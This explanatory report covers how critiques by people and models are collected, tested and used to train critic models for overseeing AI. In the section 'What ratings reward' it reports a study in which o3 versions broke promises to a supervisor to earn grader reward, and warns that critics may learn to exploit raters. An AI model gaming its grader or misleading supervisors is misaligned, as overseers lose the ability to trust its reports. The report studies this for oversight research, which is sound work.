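| A | Perfectly helpful | "A clear hour-by-hour plan." |
| B | Perfectly helpful | "Covers transport, food and costs." |
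| C | Perfectly helpful | "Friendly and easy to follow." |
| D | Mostly helpful | "Should say what to do if it rains." |
| E | Slightly helpful | "There is no 6 p.m. ferry on Sundays, so the user would be stranded." |

The rule keeps A, B and C. Nobody edits the plan, because most annotators found it perfect, and a model trained on these critiques learns to praise it. If E had instead looked at the winter timetable by mistake and the 6 p.m. ferry did run, the rule would be right to drop E. The verdicts would be the same in both cases, so no rule based only on verdicts can tell the cases apart.

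With few critics, disagreement is also a poor sign of error. Cho and Schunn (2018) used a standard statistical test to look for marks that stood apart from the rest. They estimated that about 3% of marks were true outliers, but papers with only three critics had about 15 times as many apparent outliers as that rate would predict. This is at least partly because of how the test works. If two of three critics give the same mark, the test at its usual 5% threshold flags the third mark if it differs by even one point.

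Even if most dissenters are wrong, removing them can be costly. Say that finding a hidden fault changes an annotator's verdict from good to bad, and that the project keeps three of the five annotators. The fault then survives only if at least three of them notice it:

| Chance that each annotator notices the fault | At least one of five notices | The fault survives the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Over 99% | 94% |
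| 50% | 97% | 50% |
| 20% | 67% | 6% |

The rule does little damage when faults are obvious, but it removes almost all the hidden ones, and scalable oversight needs human critics most for those.

Suppose five annotators each review the same 1,000 answers, 100 of which have a hidden fault. Each annotator has a 20% chance of noticing each hidden fault, and a 5% chance of reporting a serious fault that isn't there on each of the other 900 answers. On about 264 answers, only one or two annotators will dissent by reporting a fault, and they will be wrong on 203 of them. Someone who checked these cases would correctly conclude that dissenters are usually wrong. But a rule that discards dissenters' reports would also discard 61 of the 67 real faults that at least one annotator noticed.

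A project can recover most of these faults by checking the dissenter's claim before dropping it. Someone who hasn't rated the answer reads the claim without seeing the verdicts and looks up the timetable. If the claim is right, the project keeps the critique and discards the praise that contradicts it. If the claim is wrong, the project drops the critique. If it is a matter of taste, the project can keep the critique and note that most annotators disagreed. In the example, 264 checks would recover 61 faults, or about one for every four checks. Checking a specific claim should usually be much quicker than writing a new critique.

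These numbers are invented, so a project should start by checking a few hundred randomly chosen dissents for each kind of task. If dissenters are right 2% of the time on simple translations and 30% of the time on code, the project can keep the agreement rule for the translations and check every dissent on the code.

A critique project should also avoid rewarding critics for agreeing with each other. Cho and Schunn's 2007 system grades student reviewers partly on how closely their marks match the group average. This discourages careless marking but also gives a student who has found a hidden fault a reason not to mention it.

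### What people still add

Models now write strong critiques, so the best human critics are those who notice faults that models miss. To identify these faults, a project can have people and a critic model review the same outputs, then have experts check each fault that only one side reported. If people find few real faults that the model missed on one kind of task, the project can move those people to another kind of task.

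People may be most useful for deciding which faults matter. A model that can't pick out the key findings of a piece of research may list so many small faults that the main one is hard to find. Models also tend to rate their own answers higher than other answers, so they may fail to identify when a person's answer is better.

Human critics probably add much less when an answer has a definite result that a model can calculate. A critic who marks such an answer wrong should have to show which step fails, because the critic may be the one who is wrong.

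For someone writing critiques, knowing what the work is for may matter more than a qualification in the subject. If a model writes a report on the electricity use of data centers, another model can recheck the sums, but the analyst who asked for the report is better placed to notice that it answers a slightly different question, or that its most important number is in a footnote.

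## Testing whether critiques are any good

A critique can be specific, polite and well explained and still miss the most serious error in the work, so a project needs to measure how often its critics find serious errors. When researchers planted errors in medical papers, journal reviewers found at most a third of the major ones. Asking people to rate critiques is easier than planting errors, but people rate longer critiques higher even when the extra words add nothing.

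### Errors planted in medical papers

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Fiona Godlee of the BMJ and two colleagues took a paper the journal was about to publish, added eight errors and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found a median of two errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. The study tested whether reviewers do better when they have to sign their reports or don't know who wrote the paper, but neither made a significant difference to the number of errors found.

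The BMJ's trial of reviewer training used the same method on a larger scale. It sent each of its 607 reviewers three papers over several months, and each paper contained nine major and five minor errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The reviewers took their time, with untrained reviewers spending an average of 109 minutes on a paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

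Some reviewers were much better than others. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about problems in scientific publishing, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of errors each reviewer found in the first paper. If all the reviewers had been equally good, luck would have produced a standard deviation of at most about 1.4. The rest must come from differences in skill or effort, which is a reason to test critics individually.

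According to a summary by ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on scientific publishing, reviewers trained with either the workshop or the self-taught package found significantly more major errors at first. But Schroter and colleagues describe the effect as slight.

A count of errors can undervalue a decisive review. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer in an earlier BMJ test recalled telling the journal that the paper had fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable. The reviewer listed three flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted more. That review scores three out of eight, although an editor would hardly need the other five to decide whether to publish.

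But early stopping can't explain most of the missed errors. In the training trial, reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, even though they had not stopped at a fatal flaw. Reviewers noticed biased randomization, which can invalidate a clinical trial, more often than any other error. Yet fewer than 40% of those who didn't recommend rejection noticed it, compared with over 60% of those who did.

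How much further a critic should look after finding a fatal flaw depends on who will read the critique. A judge can reject an answer for one fatal flaw, but someone revising the answer needs to know about its other flaws too.

### Bugs planted in code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used planted errors to compare CriticGPT with people. They worked as follows:

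1. A contractor edited a program written by ChatGPT to insert subtle bugs.
2. The contractor described each bug as if they had found it in a code review.
3. The contractor checked that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this.
4. Other contractors and the models wrote critiques of the program.
5. Contractors who had the description of the bug, but didn't know who had written each critique, judged whether the critique mentioned it.

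The human critics reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks. CriticGPT still found substantially more of the bugs. Its training, mostly on programs with inserted bugs, may have helped, but ordinary ChatGPT also beat the human critics without that training. The third step should have made the test harder for the models, since it was meant to exclude bugs that a model would always catch.

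McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for the contractors' poor results, in order of importance. The contractors made fewer comments than the models, they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge (of a particular Python library, for example), and some of the bugs were hard to spot. The contractors came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and the researchers thought it was surely possible to find people who could beat the models of the time.

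McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find than naturally occurring bugs, which contractors had already caught in ChatGPT's code during ordinary work. The inserted bugs also included a different mix of errors, and CriticGPT learned not to report many types that were rare among them. On the naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the human critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and false claims, and critiques by people working with CriticGPT fell in between.

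Neither set includes the bugs that matter most for oversight, which are naturally occurring ones that nobody has caught. McAleese and colleagues looked for such errors by running CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When contractors rechecked "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6%.

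That gap probably arose partly because CriticGPT picked out worse answers and partly because its critiques helped people see what was wrong with them. Some contractors may also have believed a false criticism. Still, the result suggests that the first rater missed many faults.

A critic that finds planted bugs may not help a judge with harder problems. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct. Critiques from an early critic model didn't significantly help them, mostly because the model couldn't find the bugs either.

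### What later tests have found

Critic models have improved a lot since then. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several language models and two commercial reviewing tools. GPT-5.5 found 71, and the weakest system found 30. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers. The best systems found 71% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81% of those in machine learning papers, and the strongest found more than half of the subtle ones. Newer models have come out since both tests, so today's best critics probably find more.

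Other tests have produced much lower figures. In *FLAWS* (2025), GPT-5 identified 39% of 713 errors that undermined a paper's main claims, even when allowed ten guesses per paper. In *ProReviewer* (2026), a system built on a small model found 27% of the errors in 115 papers, while a competing system built on a model about 50 times larger found 21%.

Detection rates depend heavily on how hard the researchers make the errors to find. Litvak had to discard a first set of errors because the models found them too easily, and made the next set harder partly by deleting information from the papers. A detection rate is therefore useful for comparing critics on the same errors but means little by itself. GPT-5.5's 71% and the BMJ reviewers' 30% don't show that the model is more than twice as good, because the papers and errors were different.

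Neither Litvak nor Zubeldia and colleagues had people review the same papers, so their tests don't show how human critics now compare. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) provides indirect evidence from a survey of participants in a large AI conference. They preferred AI reviews to human ones for technical accuracy, but found the AI reviews too long and weak at identifying which issues were significant.

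Every system missed the same seven of Litvak's errors, all of which were omissions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. This suggests asking human critics to look for what is missing, though a project would need to test whether they are any better at it than the systems.

Different models also missed different errors. All the systems together found 93 of the 100 errors, but running the same model three times turned up no new ones. A project that wants to catch more errors should therefore add a different model before paying to rerun the same one.

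Models seem to benefit from detailed instructions more than the student reviewers in Xiong and colleagues' study did. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions. Its detection rate on the machine-learning papers was 44% with the one-sentence request and 72% with the detailed instructions. A project that compares people with a carelessly prompted model could easily overestimate what people add.

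A critic can also get a high detection rate by objecting to everything. Litvak didn't check for false claims, and GPT-5.5's 71 successes came with 512 comments, about 51 per paper. Zubeldia and colleagues did check, using an unaltered copy of each paper. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the criticisms of these copies were clearly false. Criticisms of the mathematics were wrong more often, with 30% judged false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

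Software and panels of language models made these judgments, so some may be wrong. The mathematics checker was also part of a reviewing system that the researchers had built and were testing, which could have favoured that system.

A false-claim rate can be misleading without the counts, because it can rise even when readers have fewer false claims to deal with. On the machine-learning papers, the longer instructions reduced GPT-5.5's false criticisms from 12 to 9, but its false-claim rate rose from 9% to 13% because it made only 69 criticisms overall instead of 131.

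Finally, a test should score the critique the reader will see. *ProReviewer* sometimes recorded an error in its working log but left it out of the final review. People may also notice a fault but decide it isn't worth mentioning.

### Why longer critiques get higher ratings

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, ran a randomized trial with reviews from NeurIPS, another leading AI conference. They padded ten reviews by repeating the summary, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers. This increased the average length from 268 words to 755 but added no new content. Each of 458 experienced reviewers then rated one review, in either its original or padded form.

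On a seven-point scale, the originals averaged 3.73 and the padded versions 4.29. Padding raised scores for coverage more than for any other criterion, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. This is especially worrying because a project might ask about coverage to find out whether critics are missing things. The padding was extreme, so ordinary differences in length may have smaller effects, but critics paid according to their ratings would still have a reason to write more.

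Extra length in a critique can be useful. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to mention the planted bug, but also more likely to contain nitpicks and false claims. A single rating can't show whether the extra length was worth it.

Ratings also depend on who gives them. During data collection, the contractors who inserted bugs rated their own critiques alongside the models', and they typically rated their own higher than independent raters did. Goldberg and colleagues found a related bias among authors. They compared pairs of reviews of the same paper that were similar in length and that other people had rated about equally. Authors rated the review recommending acceptance 1.4 points higher than the one recommending rejection. An annotator who has already praised an answer may be similarly harsh on a critique that finds fault with it, so a project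 should get its ratings from someone else.

Ratings are noisy as well as biased. Goldberg and colleagues estimated that for each unit of variance due to the quality of the review, about 0.43 units came from some raters being harsher than others and 1.47 from individual quirks. A single rating therefore has a reliability of 1 / (1 + 0.43 + 1.47), or 0.34. Averaging three ratings would raise it to 0.61 but wouldn't remove the preference for length, because the raters share it.

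Ratings do contain some information. Goldberg and colleagues cite a study in which medical editors' ratings of reviews were somewhat correlated with how many known flaws the reviewers had found. Such ratings may be good enough for spotting careless critics, but they are a weak basis for choosing between two competent ones.

### How much experts disagree

A project could instead compare each critique with an expert's verdict on the same answer, but experts often disagree. In 2014, NeurIPS gave 166 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 43 (26%). Since each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, random decisions would have differed on about 39%. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) estimates that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

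The conference ran the experiment again in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the rate of inconsistent decisions falls to 16% if decisions the committees marked as borderline don't count as conflicts. So some of the disagreement was about papers that could reasonably have gone either way.

People disagree about critiques too. When two raters in Goldberg and colleagues' study compared the same two reviews, they ranked them in opposite orders about 30% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from random ratings. Contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study also often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but they agreed more when they had a description of a planted bug. They agreed most on whether a critique mentioned that bug. A project should therefore give its raters a known fault to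 look for whenever it can.

### A scoring form

McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to score each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the known bug, missed any other severe problem, contained at least one nitpick, contained at least one false problem and was concise. The contractors also gave an overall score and explained their ratings. These are useful questions, but "at least one nitpick" doesn't distinguish one nitpick from ten, and no question asks whether a reader could act on the critique. A simpler form could use counts:

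| Item | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Serious faults found | Count how many faults the critique identifies from a list that an expert made beforehand. A fault is serious if it could lead the user to a harmful or wrong decision. |
| False claims | Check each claim and count those that are wrong. |
| Nitpicks | Count the correct criticisms of things that hardly matter. |
| Could a reader act? | For each serious fault found, ask someone who hasn't seen the list what they would change. |

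If a critic reports a serious fault that isn't on the list, an expert should check it. If the fault is real, the project should add it to the list and rescore the other critiques. Without this step, the form would penalize critics for finding faults the expert missed.

### Two critiques of one answer

Suppose a user asks how to preserve green beans in jars, and a model answers:

> Pack the beans into clean jars, add a teaspoon of salt to each and cover them with boiling water. Close the lids and boil the jars in a large pot for 45 minutes. The beans will keep in a cupboard for up to a year.

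This could kill someone. Boiling water isn't hot enough to destroy the spores that cause botulism, and they can grow in a sealed jar of beans because beans contain little acid. The user needs a pressure canner, which reaches a higher temperature.

The first critic writes:

> This answer is clear and practical, and it covers preparation, cooking and storage. A numbered list would make the steps easier to follow, and the answer should remind the user to write the date on each lid. It should also double the salt, because salt preserves the beans. It could also suggest how to serve them.

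The second critic writes:

> Boiling water doesn't get hot enough to kill botulism spores, which can grow in sealed jars of beans. Tell the user to use a pressure canner.

| Item | Long critique | Short critique |
|---|---|---|
| Serious faults found | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| False claims | 1 (the salt is only for flavour) | 0 |
| Nitpicks | 3 | 0 |
| Could a reader act? | No serious fault to act on | Yes |

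The short critique is clearly better, but a rater who knows nothing about preserving food sees one alarming claim beside four reasonable-looking improvements, and might rate the long critique 5 out of 7 for helpfulness and the short one 4.

A rater who slightly preferred the short critique's content could still wrongly rank the long one higher. For example, on content alone, the rater might give the short critique 4.5 and the long one 4.2. The long critique is about three times the length of the short one, much like the padded reviews in Goldberg and colleagues' trial. If its length raised its score by 0.56, as in that trial, it would score 4.76. A project that paid by this rating would then pay more for the long critique, even though it left the user in danger.

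The form avoids this by having someone who understands food safety list the faults once. Ordinary raters can then tell whether each critique mentions botulism. An expert may still have to check unfamiliar claims, such as the one about salt.

### Combining the scores

To choose between critics, a project also has to decide how many nitpicks or false claims it will tolerate for each serious fault found. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI approached this for an automated code reviewer. They value a comment at

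P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that fixing a real bug early saves 60 minutes, that any comment takes 5 minutes to check, and that a false alarm wastes another 10. A bug report with a 70% chance of being right then saves (0.7 × 60) − 5 − (0.3 × 10) = 34 minutes on average. Pointing out a typo might save one minute, so the comment loses 4 minutes even if it is certainly right, and nine comments like that would lose more time than the bug report saves.

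The formula scores only the comments a critic makes, so an empty critique gets zero no matter how dangerous the program is. The project therefore still needs to count the serious faults each critic misses. Data from ordinary use have the same gap. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments, but that percentage doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

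The right balance between missed mistakes and false alarms also depends on the reader. Trębacz and colleagues let their reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. For automated checks during training, they preferred to catch as many mistakes as possible, even with more false alarms. A human judge with dozens of answers to review is more like the programmers.

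A project also needs enough planted errors to distinguish between its critics. If a critic finds 10 out of 20, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, so the test can identify only very good or very bad critics. With 100 errors, the margin falls to about 10 points. Few projects can give every critic 100 planted errors at once, but a project can mix a few into each week's ordinary work and add up the results.

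## Training a critic on human critiques and human ratings

A project that has collected good critiques can train a critic model to imitate them. It can also have people rate the model's critiques and train the model to write ones that score well. Critic models trained in these ways have helped people find more faults, but there is much less evidence that they help people reach the right verdict. Both methods can also cause problems, such as critiques that make factual claims the model has no basis for.

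### Imitating human critiques

To build their critic, Saunders and colleagues paid contractors by the hour to write summaries, critiques and revisions. They then fine-tuned a single model on a set of linked tasks:

| Task | What the model sees | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | A passage and a question | A short summary that answers the question |
| Detect | The same, plus an answer | Whether the answer has a flaw (yes or no) |
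| Criticize | The same as for detection | A critique that points out one flaw |
| Check | The same, plus a critique | Whether the critique is valid and helpful (yes or no) |
| Revise | The same as for checking | A better answer |

One model was deliberately trained on everything, so that if it has the knowledge to recognise a mistake in its own answer, the critic should have that knowledge too.

The researchers collected the data in three rounds:

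1. Contractors wrote questions about each passage and answered them. Sometimes they also wrote a misleading answer, with a serious flaw that a reader would take a long time to find.
2. The researchers trained a model on the honest answers and had it answer more questions. Contractors rated its answers from 1 to 7, criticized them and often revised them.
3. The researchers added this work to the training data and had the new model write 8 to 16 critiques of each answer. Contractors marked which ones were valid and helpful, and could add a better one.

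For summaries alone, this produced about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgments of critiques for training.

Contractors were instructed to make one specific point in each critique and to avoid remarks like "This answer could be better". They listed the most important flaws first and graded each as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as severe as the one before. They had to write a critique for any answer they rated below 7. This rule prevents unexplained low ratings, but it also lets a contractor in a hurry skip the critique by giving a 7. The researchers usually gave 5% of the tasks to ten contractors each, to see how well they agreed.

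The critic learned only from critiques of flawed answers, so it produces a criticism even when an answer is perfect. A developer can use the detection task to compensate for this by first checking the probability the model assigns to a flaw, then asking for a critique only if that probability is high.

Contractors found the trained critic's critiques helpful more often than a general-purpose model's, but much less often than human critiques. The trained critic's critiques improved revisions only when the researchers generated several and kept the one with the highest predicted helpfulness. Even then, generating eight revisions without a critique and keeping the best may have worked better.

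### Faults a model detects but doesn't describe

A model may detect a bad answer without being able to explain why it is bad. To measure this gap, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them in two ways. In one, they chose the answer that the model rated less likely to have a flaw. In the other, the model critiqued both answers, a person judged how valid and severe the critiques were, and the researchers chose the answer with the less serious flaw.

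One measure was how often people preferred the answer a method chose to an answer picked at random from the same two. The random pick is the chosen answer half the time, which counts as half a win. If a method picks the better answer with probability p, its win rate is therefore 0.25 + 0.5p, ignoring answers of equal quality. Guessing gives a win rate of 50%, and always picking the better answer gives 75%. A model that picked correctly 80% of the time by detection and 70% of the time through critiques would have win rates of 65% and 60%, a gap of five points.

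For summaries, detection worked better than critiques, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models. Saunders and colleagues point out that some of the gap may come from a model recognising a contractor's writing style and guessing that this contractor's summaries tend to be worse, rather than from knowing about faults that it leaves out of its critiques. For adding numbers and for multiple-choice reading questions, critiques did better than detection, probably because a program that knew the right answers checked each critique.

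McAleese and colleagues found that critics can also find bugs in programs that a detector misjudges. They trained models to classify programs by whether someone had inserted a bug. In the 10% of cases where their largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critic models still found the bug about 54% of the time. A developer therefore shouldn't use a detector alone to decide which answers need a critique. When the detector reports a flaw that the critic can't describe, that answer is worth sending to a human critic.

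### Training on ratings

CriticGPT learned from ratings, through a version of RLHF. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They had a model write several critiques of each program.
2. Contractors compared the critiques side by side and rated them on several features and on overall quality.
3. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings.
4. They trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.
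5. When using the critic, they generated many critiques and searched for the best one.

Contractors rated critiques side by side because people's ratings are more consistent within a comparison than across separate tasks. For most of the training data, the contractors had inserted a bug into the program themselves, so they knew at least one thing a good critique should mention. Without a known bug, raters may be swayed by style, accept an obscure claim they can't check, or overlook a fault that every critique missed.

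This seems to have mattered, because critics trained only on ratings of unmodified programs did much worse on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs. GPT-4 rather than people judged the critiques in this comparison, but the result fits the finding that contractors agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to look for.

Training on ratings also made the critic more cautious. Before the search step, it made fewer false claims than ordinary ChatGPT, but it could be less thorough on naturally occurring bugs. The search was a way to recover some of that thoroughness.

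### A bonus for longer critiques

CriticGPT's critiques consist of passages quoted from the program, each followed by a comment. The search forces the model to start by quoting a passage and generates four possible critiques. It keeps the two with the highest reward scores, forces each to quote another passage, and generates four continuations of each. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. The search then picks the one that maximizes

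reward score + b × number of quoted passages,

where b is a bonus set by the developer. A larger b favours longer critiques. Here is an invented example with three of the 28, each containing one nitpick in addition to the real bugs and false claims:

| Critique | Passages quoted | Real bugs | False claims | Total if b = 0 | Total if b = 0.3 | Total if b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | **2.0** | 2.6 | 3.2 |
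| B | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | **2.8** | 4.0 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 2.5 | **4.6** |

B has two more comments than A but a reward score 0.4 lower, so it ranks above A once the bonus exceeds 0.2 per comment. C has three more comments than B and a score 1.2 lower, so it ranks above B once the bonus exceeds 0.4. Raising the bonus from 0 to 0.6 therefore changes the top choice from A to C, which identifies two more bugs but makes three more false claims.

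The developer can change b without retraining the critic, so different readers can get different values. McAleese and colleagues don't know which value is best for people who rate answers during RLHF. To find out, they would have to collect ratings and train a model separately for each value, which they considered too expensive.

The bonus also relies on the reward model giving padded critiques lower scores. If the raters preferred long critiques just because they were long, as the reviewers in Goldberg and colleagues' trial did, the reward score already includes an implicit bonus for length.

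### Whether critiques help human judges

Saunders and colleagues asked contractors to find as many flaws as they could in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model. Those with help found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were major or critical. Contractors working alone rated the model's summaries 5.6 out of 7 on average and found a flaw in 54% of them. Those with help gave an average rating of 4.9 and found a flaw in 78%.

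Lower ratings could mean that the contractors had become more accurate or just harsher. The misleading answers are a better test because their writers had recorded the intended flaw. Contractors found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged a similar share of critiques to be valid whether contractors had help (71%) or not (73%).

Contractors with help wrote more critiques overall, and these figures imply that they also wrote more invalid ones, about 0.39 per answer compared with 0.23 without help. Because every misleading answer had a flaw, the test couldn't measure how often a critique led someone to reject a good answer.

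That risk could cancel out the benefit. Suppose a judge reviews 100 answers, 20 of which have a serious flaw. Working alone, the judge catches 8 of the 20 and wrongly rejects 4 good answers, so 84 verdicts are right. With a critic's help, the judge catches 16, but persuasive false criticisms lead them to reject 14 good answers, so only 82 verdicts are right.

Experiments that measured verdicts have had mixed results:

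- In an early experiment by Saunders and colleagues, contractors chose between answers. Critiques written by people made their choices significantly more accurate, as measured against the combined judgment of five others. Critiques written by the model made little difference.
- McAleese and colleagues' critic didn't significantly help contractors choose the correct solution to hard programming problems.
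- Parrish and colleagues (2022), whom Saunders and colleagues cite, found that a single round of debate didn't help people answer hard reading questions.
- In Bowman and colleagues' study, people working with a model answered questions more accurately than either could alone. But they had a conversation with the model, which gave them a chance to question its claims.

Persuasiveness isn't always harmful. McAleese and colleagues cite a study by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which judges of debates between models tended to be more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. In a debate, an opponent can expose a false claim, but a judge who reads a single critique has to find the mistake alone. One easy safeguard is to show the judge a second critique arguing against the first, though a project should test whether this helps.

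The test should include correct answers as well as flawed ones. For each kind, some judges would see no critique, some a sound one, and some a convincing but false one. A sound critique of a correct answer would be a statement that the critic found no fault. The results would show how many correct answers judges reject because of false critiques, which a count of flaws can't show.

### People as a filter

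People can also help by editing a critic model's work. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors critiques written by CriticGPT and let them make changes. The contractors often kept or deleted comments, but less often reworded them or added new ones. The edited critiques were more thorough than those of people working alone and contained fewer nitpicks and false claims than CriticGPT's own. At the same rate of false claims, contractors working with CriticGPT were more thorough than CriticGPT alone at any setting of the length bonus.

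However, the teams weren't more thorough than CriticGPT at its usual setting, so people mainly contributed by removing bad comments. The design may be partly responsible, because a contractor who starts from a finished critique may check its claims without looking for other faults. To find faults that the model misses, a project should have people write their own critiques before they see the model's. They can then combine the two and delete the mistakes.

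### What imitation copies

A critic trained to imitate people also learns which flaws they tend to point out. One of Saunders and colleagues' randomly chosen examples is a summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights that misspells "principles" as "principals". The model wrote five different critiques, all about that word. Two wrongly suggested adding a letter, and a contractor marked the three correct ones as helpful.

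The model's own helpfulness scores ranked the two wrong corrections well below the others, so a filter could have removed them. But a filter for valid critiques would have kept three comments about one spelling mistake and none about whether the summary was accurate. The severity grades could have helped if the researchers had trained the model to predict them too.

Saunders and colleagues also note that a model trained only by imitation is unlikely to write a critique that no contractor would have written. This seriously limits its use in scalable oversight, where the most important faults are the ones people miss.

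Critic models that imitate other models have similar problems. *RefCritic* (2025) reports that critics fine-tuned on filtered, model-written critiques became better at judging whether solutions to maths problems were correct, but often made vague suggestions or repeated the question. In *DeepCritic* (2025), Yang, Chen and colleagues found that critic models tend to follow the reasoning of the solution they are checking and so repeat its mistakes.

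To fix this, they had a model criticize each step of a solution, then either criticize the step again by a different method or look for mistakes in the first critique. They kept only solutions for which the second verdict on every step matched a human label. In the data they kept, the first verdict was wrong on 14% of the faulty steps and 3% of the sound ones. People only mark which steps are right and don't write any critiques, which is a sensible use of scarce experts when a model can write a good explanation but can't be trusted to reach the right verdict.

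### What ratings reward

A model trained on ratings may learn to please the rater. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and a second copy on documents that described the reverse.

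The researchers then gave the models a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's behaviour depended much more on what it had learned the grader rewards.

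The same thing could happen to a critic, although this experiment didn't test critics and its models were trained differently from CriticGPT. A critic that has learned what raters believe instead of what is true would be accurate about claims they can easily check and unreliable about the rest. To test for this, a project could have experts check a sample of both kinds of claims. If false claims are much more common among those that ordinary raters can't check, and the gap grows during training, the critic is probably learning to exploit the raters.

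### Comments based on knowledge the model lacks

Even a correct comment can be bad training data if it relies on information the model didn't have. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined how clinicians edit medical notes drafted by a language model. Using notes from 30,000 real patient visits, they estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input didn't support. For example, a doctor may add a test result that arrived after the model wrote its draft. The note becomes more accurate, but a model trained to produce it from the original input learns to make up test results.

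The real edits weren't public, so the researchers tested this on simulated ones. They had small language models draft hospital discharge summaries, then had GPT-5.5 edit the drafts to make them more like clinicians' summaries. They fine-tuned each small model on its edited drafts, either keeping every edit or first undoing those that the patient's earlier notes didn't support.

Training on all the edits made the models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the patients' notes. For one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, a measure of shared medical terms rose from 0.25 to 0.38, while its accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. Removing the unsupported edits largely prevented the loss of accuracy and kept much of the improvement. Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, they found the original models' summaries better supported than those of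 the models trained on all edits. In nine, they found that the models trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the originals.

The researchers also tried removing edits that reflected a clinician's personal preferences. This sometimes made the summaries more faithful but less like the clinicians'. The software that classified edits as personal or not matched experts' judgments only 52% of the time, so this filter probably removed some useful edits.

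Training on human critiques can teach a critic model to state facts without checking them. HelpSteer3's annotators could look up facts on the internet, and one of them might write that a museum closed in March. A model that learns to imitate this comment without internet access learns to make such claims with no way to verify them. The developer can put the annotator's source in the model's input, let the model search, or leave the comment out of training. A reviser should still get the comment, because it corrects the answer.

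### Learning to solve problems by criticizing solutions

Training on critiques may also make a model better at the task itself. In critique fine-tuning, a model sees a question and an answer that may be wrong, and learns to write a critique of the answer. Researchers then test it on new questions, which it answers directly. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, tried this with 50,000 questions, mostly about mathematics, and critiques written by GPT-4o. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on answers to the questions. These are the average scores on six maths benchmarks:

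| Model | Before training | After the best training on answers | After training on critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 20.3 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 38.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored 55.2 when the researchers used only shorter critiques, so the gain over training on answers doesn't seem to come just from critiques usually being longer. Critique quality made a larger difference. With critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the score was 52.0, only slightly above the best result from training on answers. Even among GPT-4o's critiques, about 20% of the 50 that the researchers checked contained mistakes.

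The result resembles the finding that students write better after reviewing other people's papers, but the mechanism may be different. A critique of a wrong solution often explains both the mistake and the correct method, while a reference answer contains only the method. The trained models also didn't become reliable critics of themselves, since they did worse when they criticized and revised their own answers than when they answered directly.

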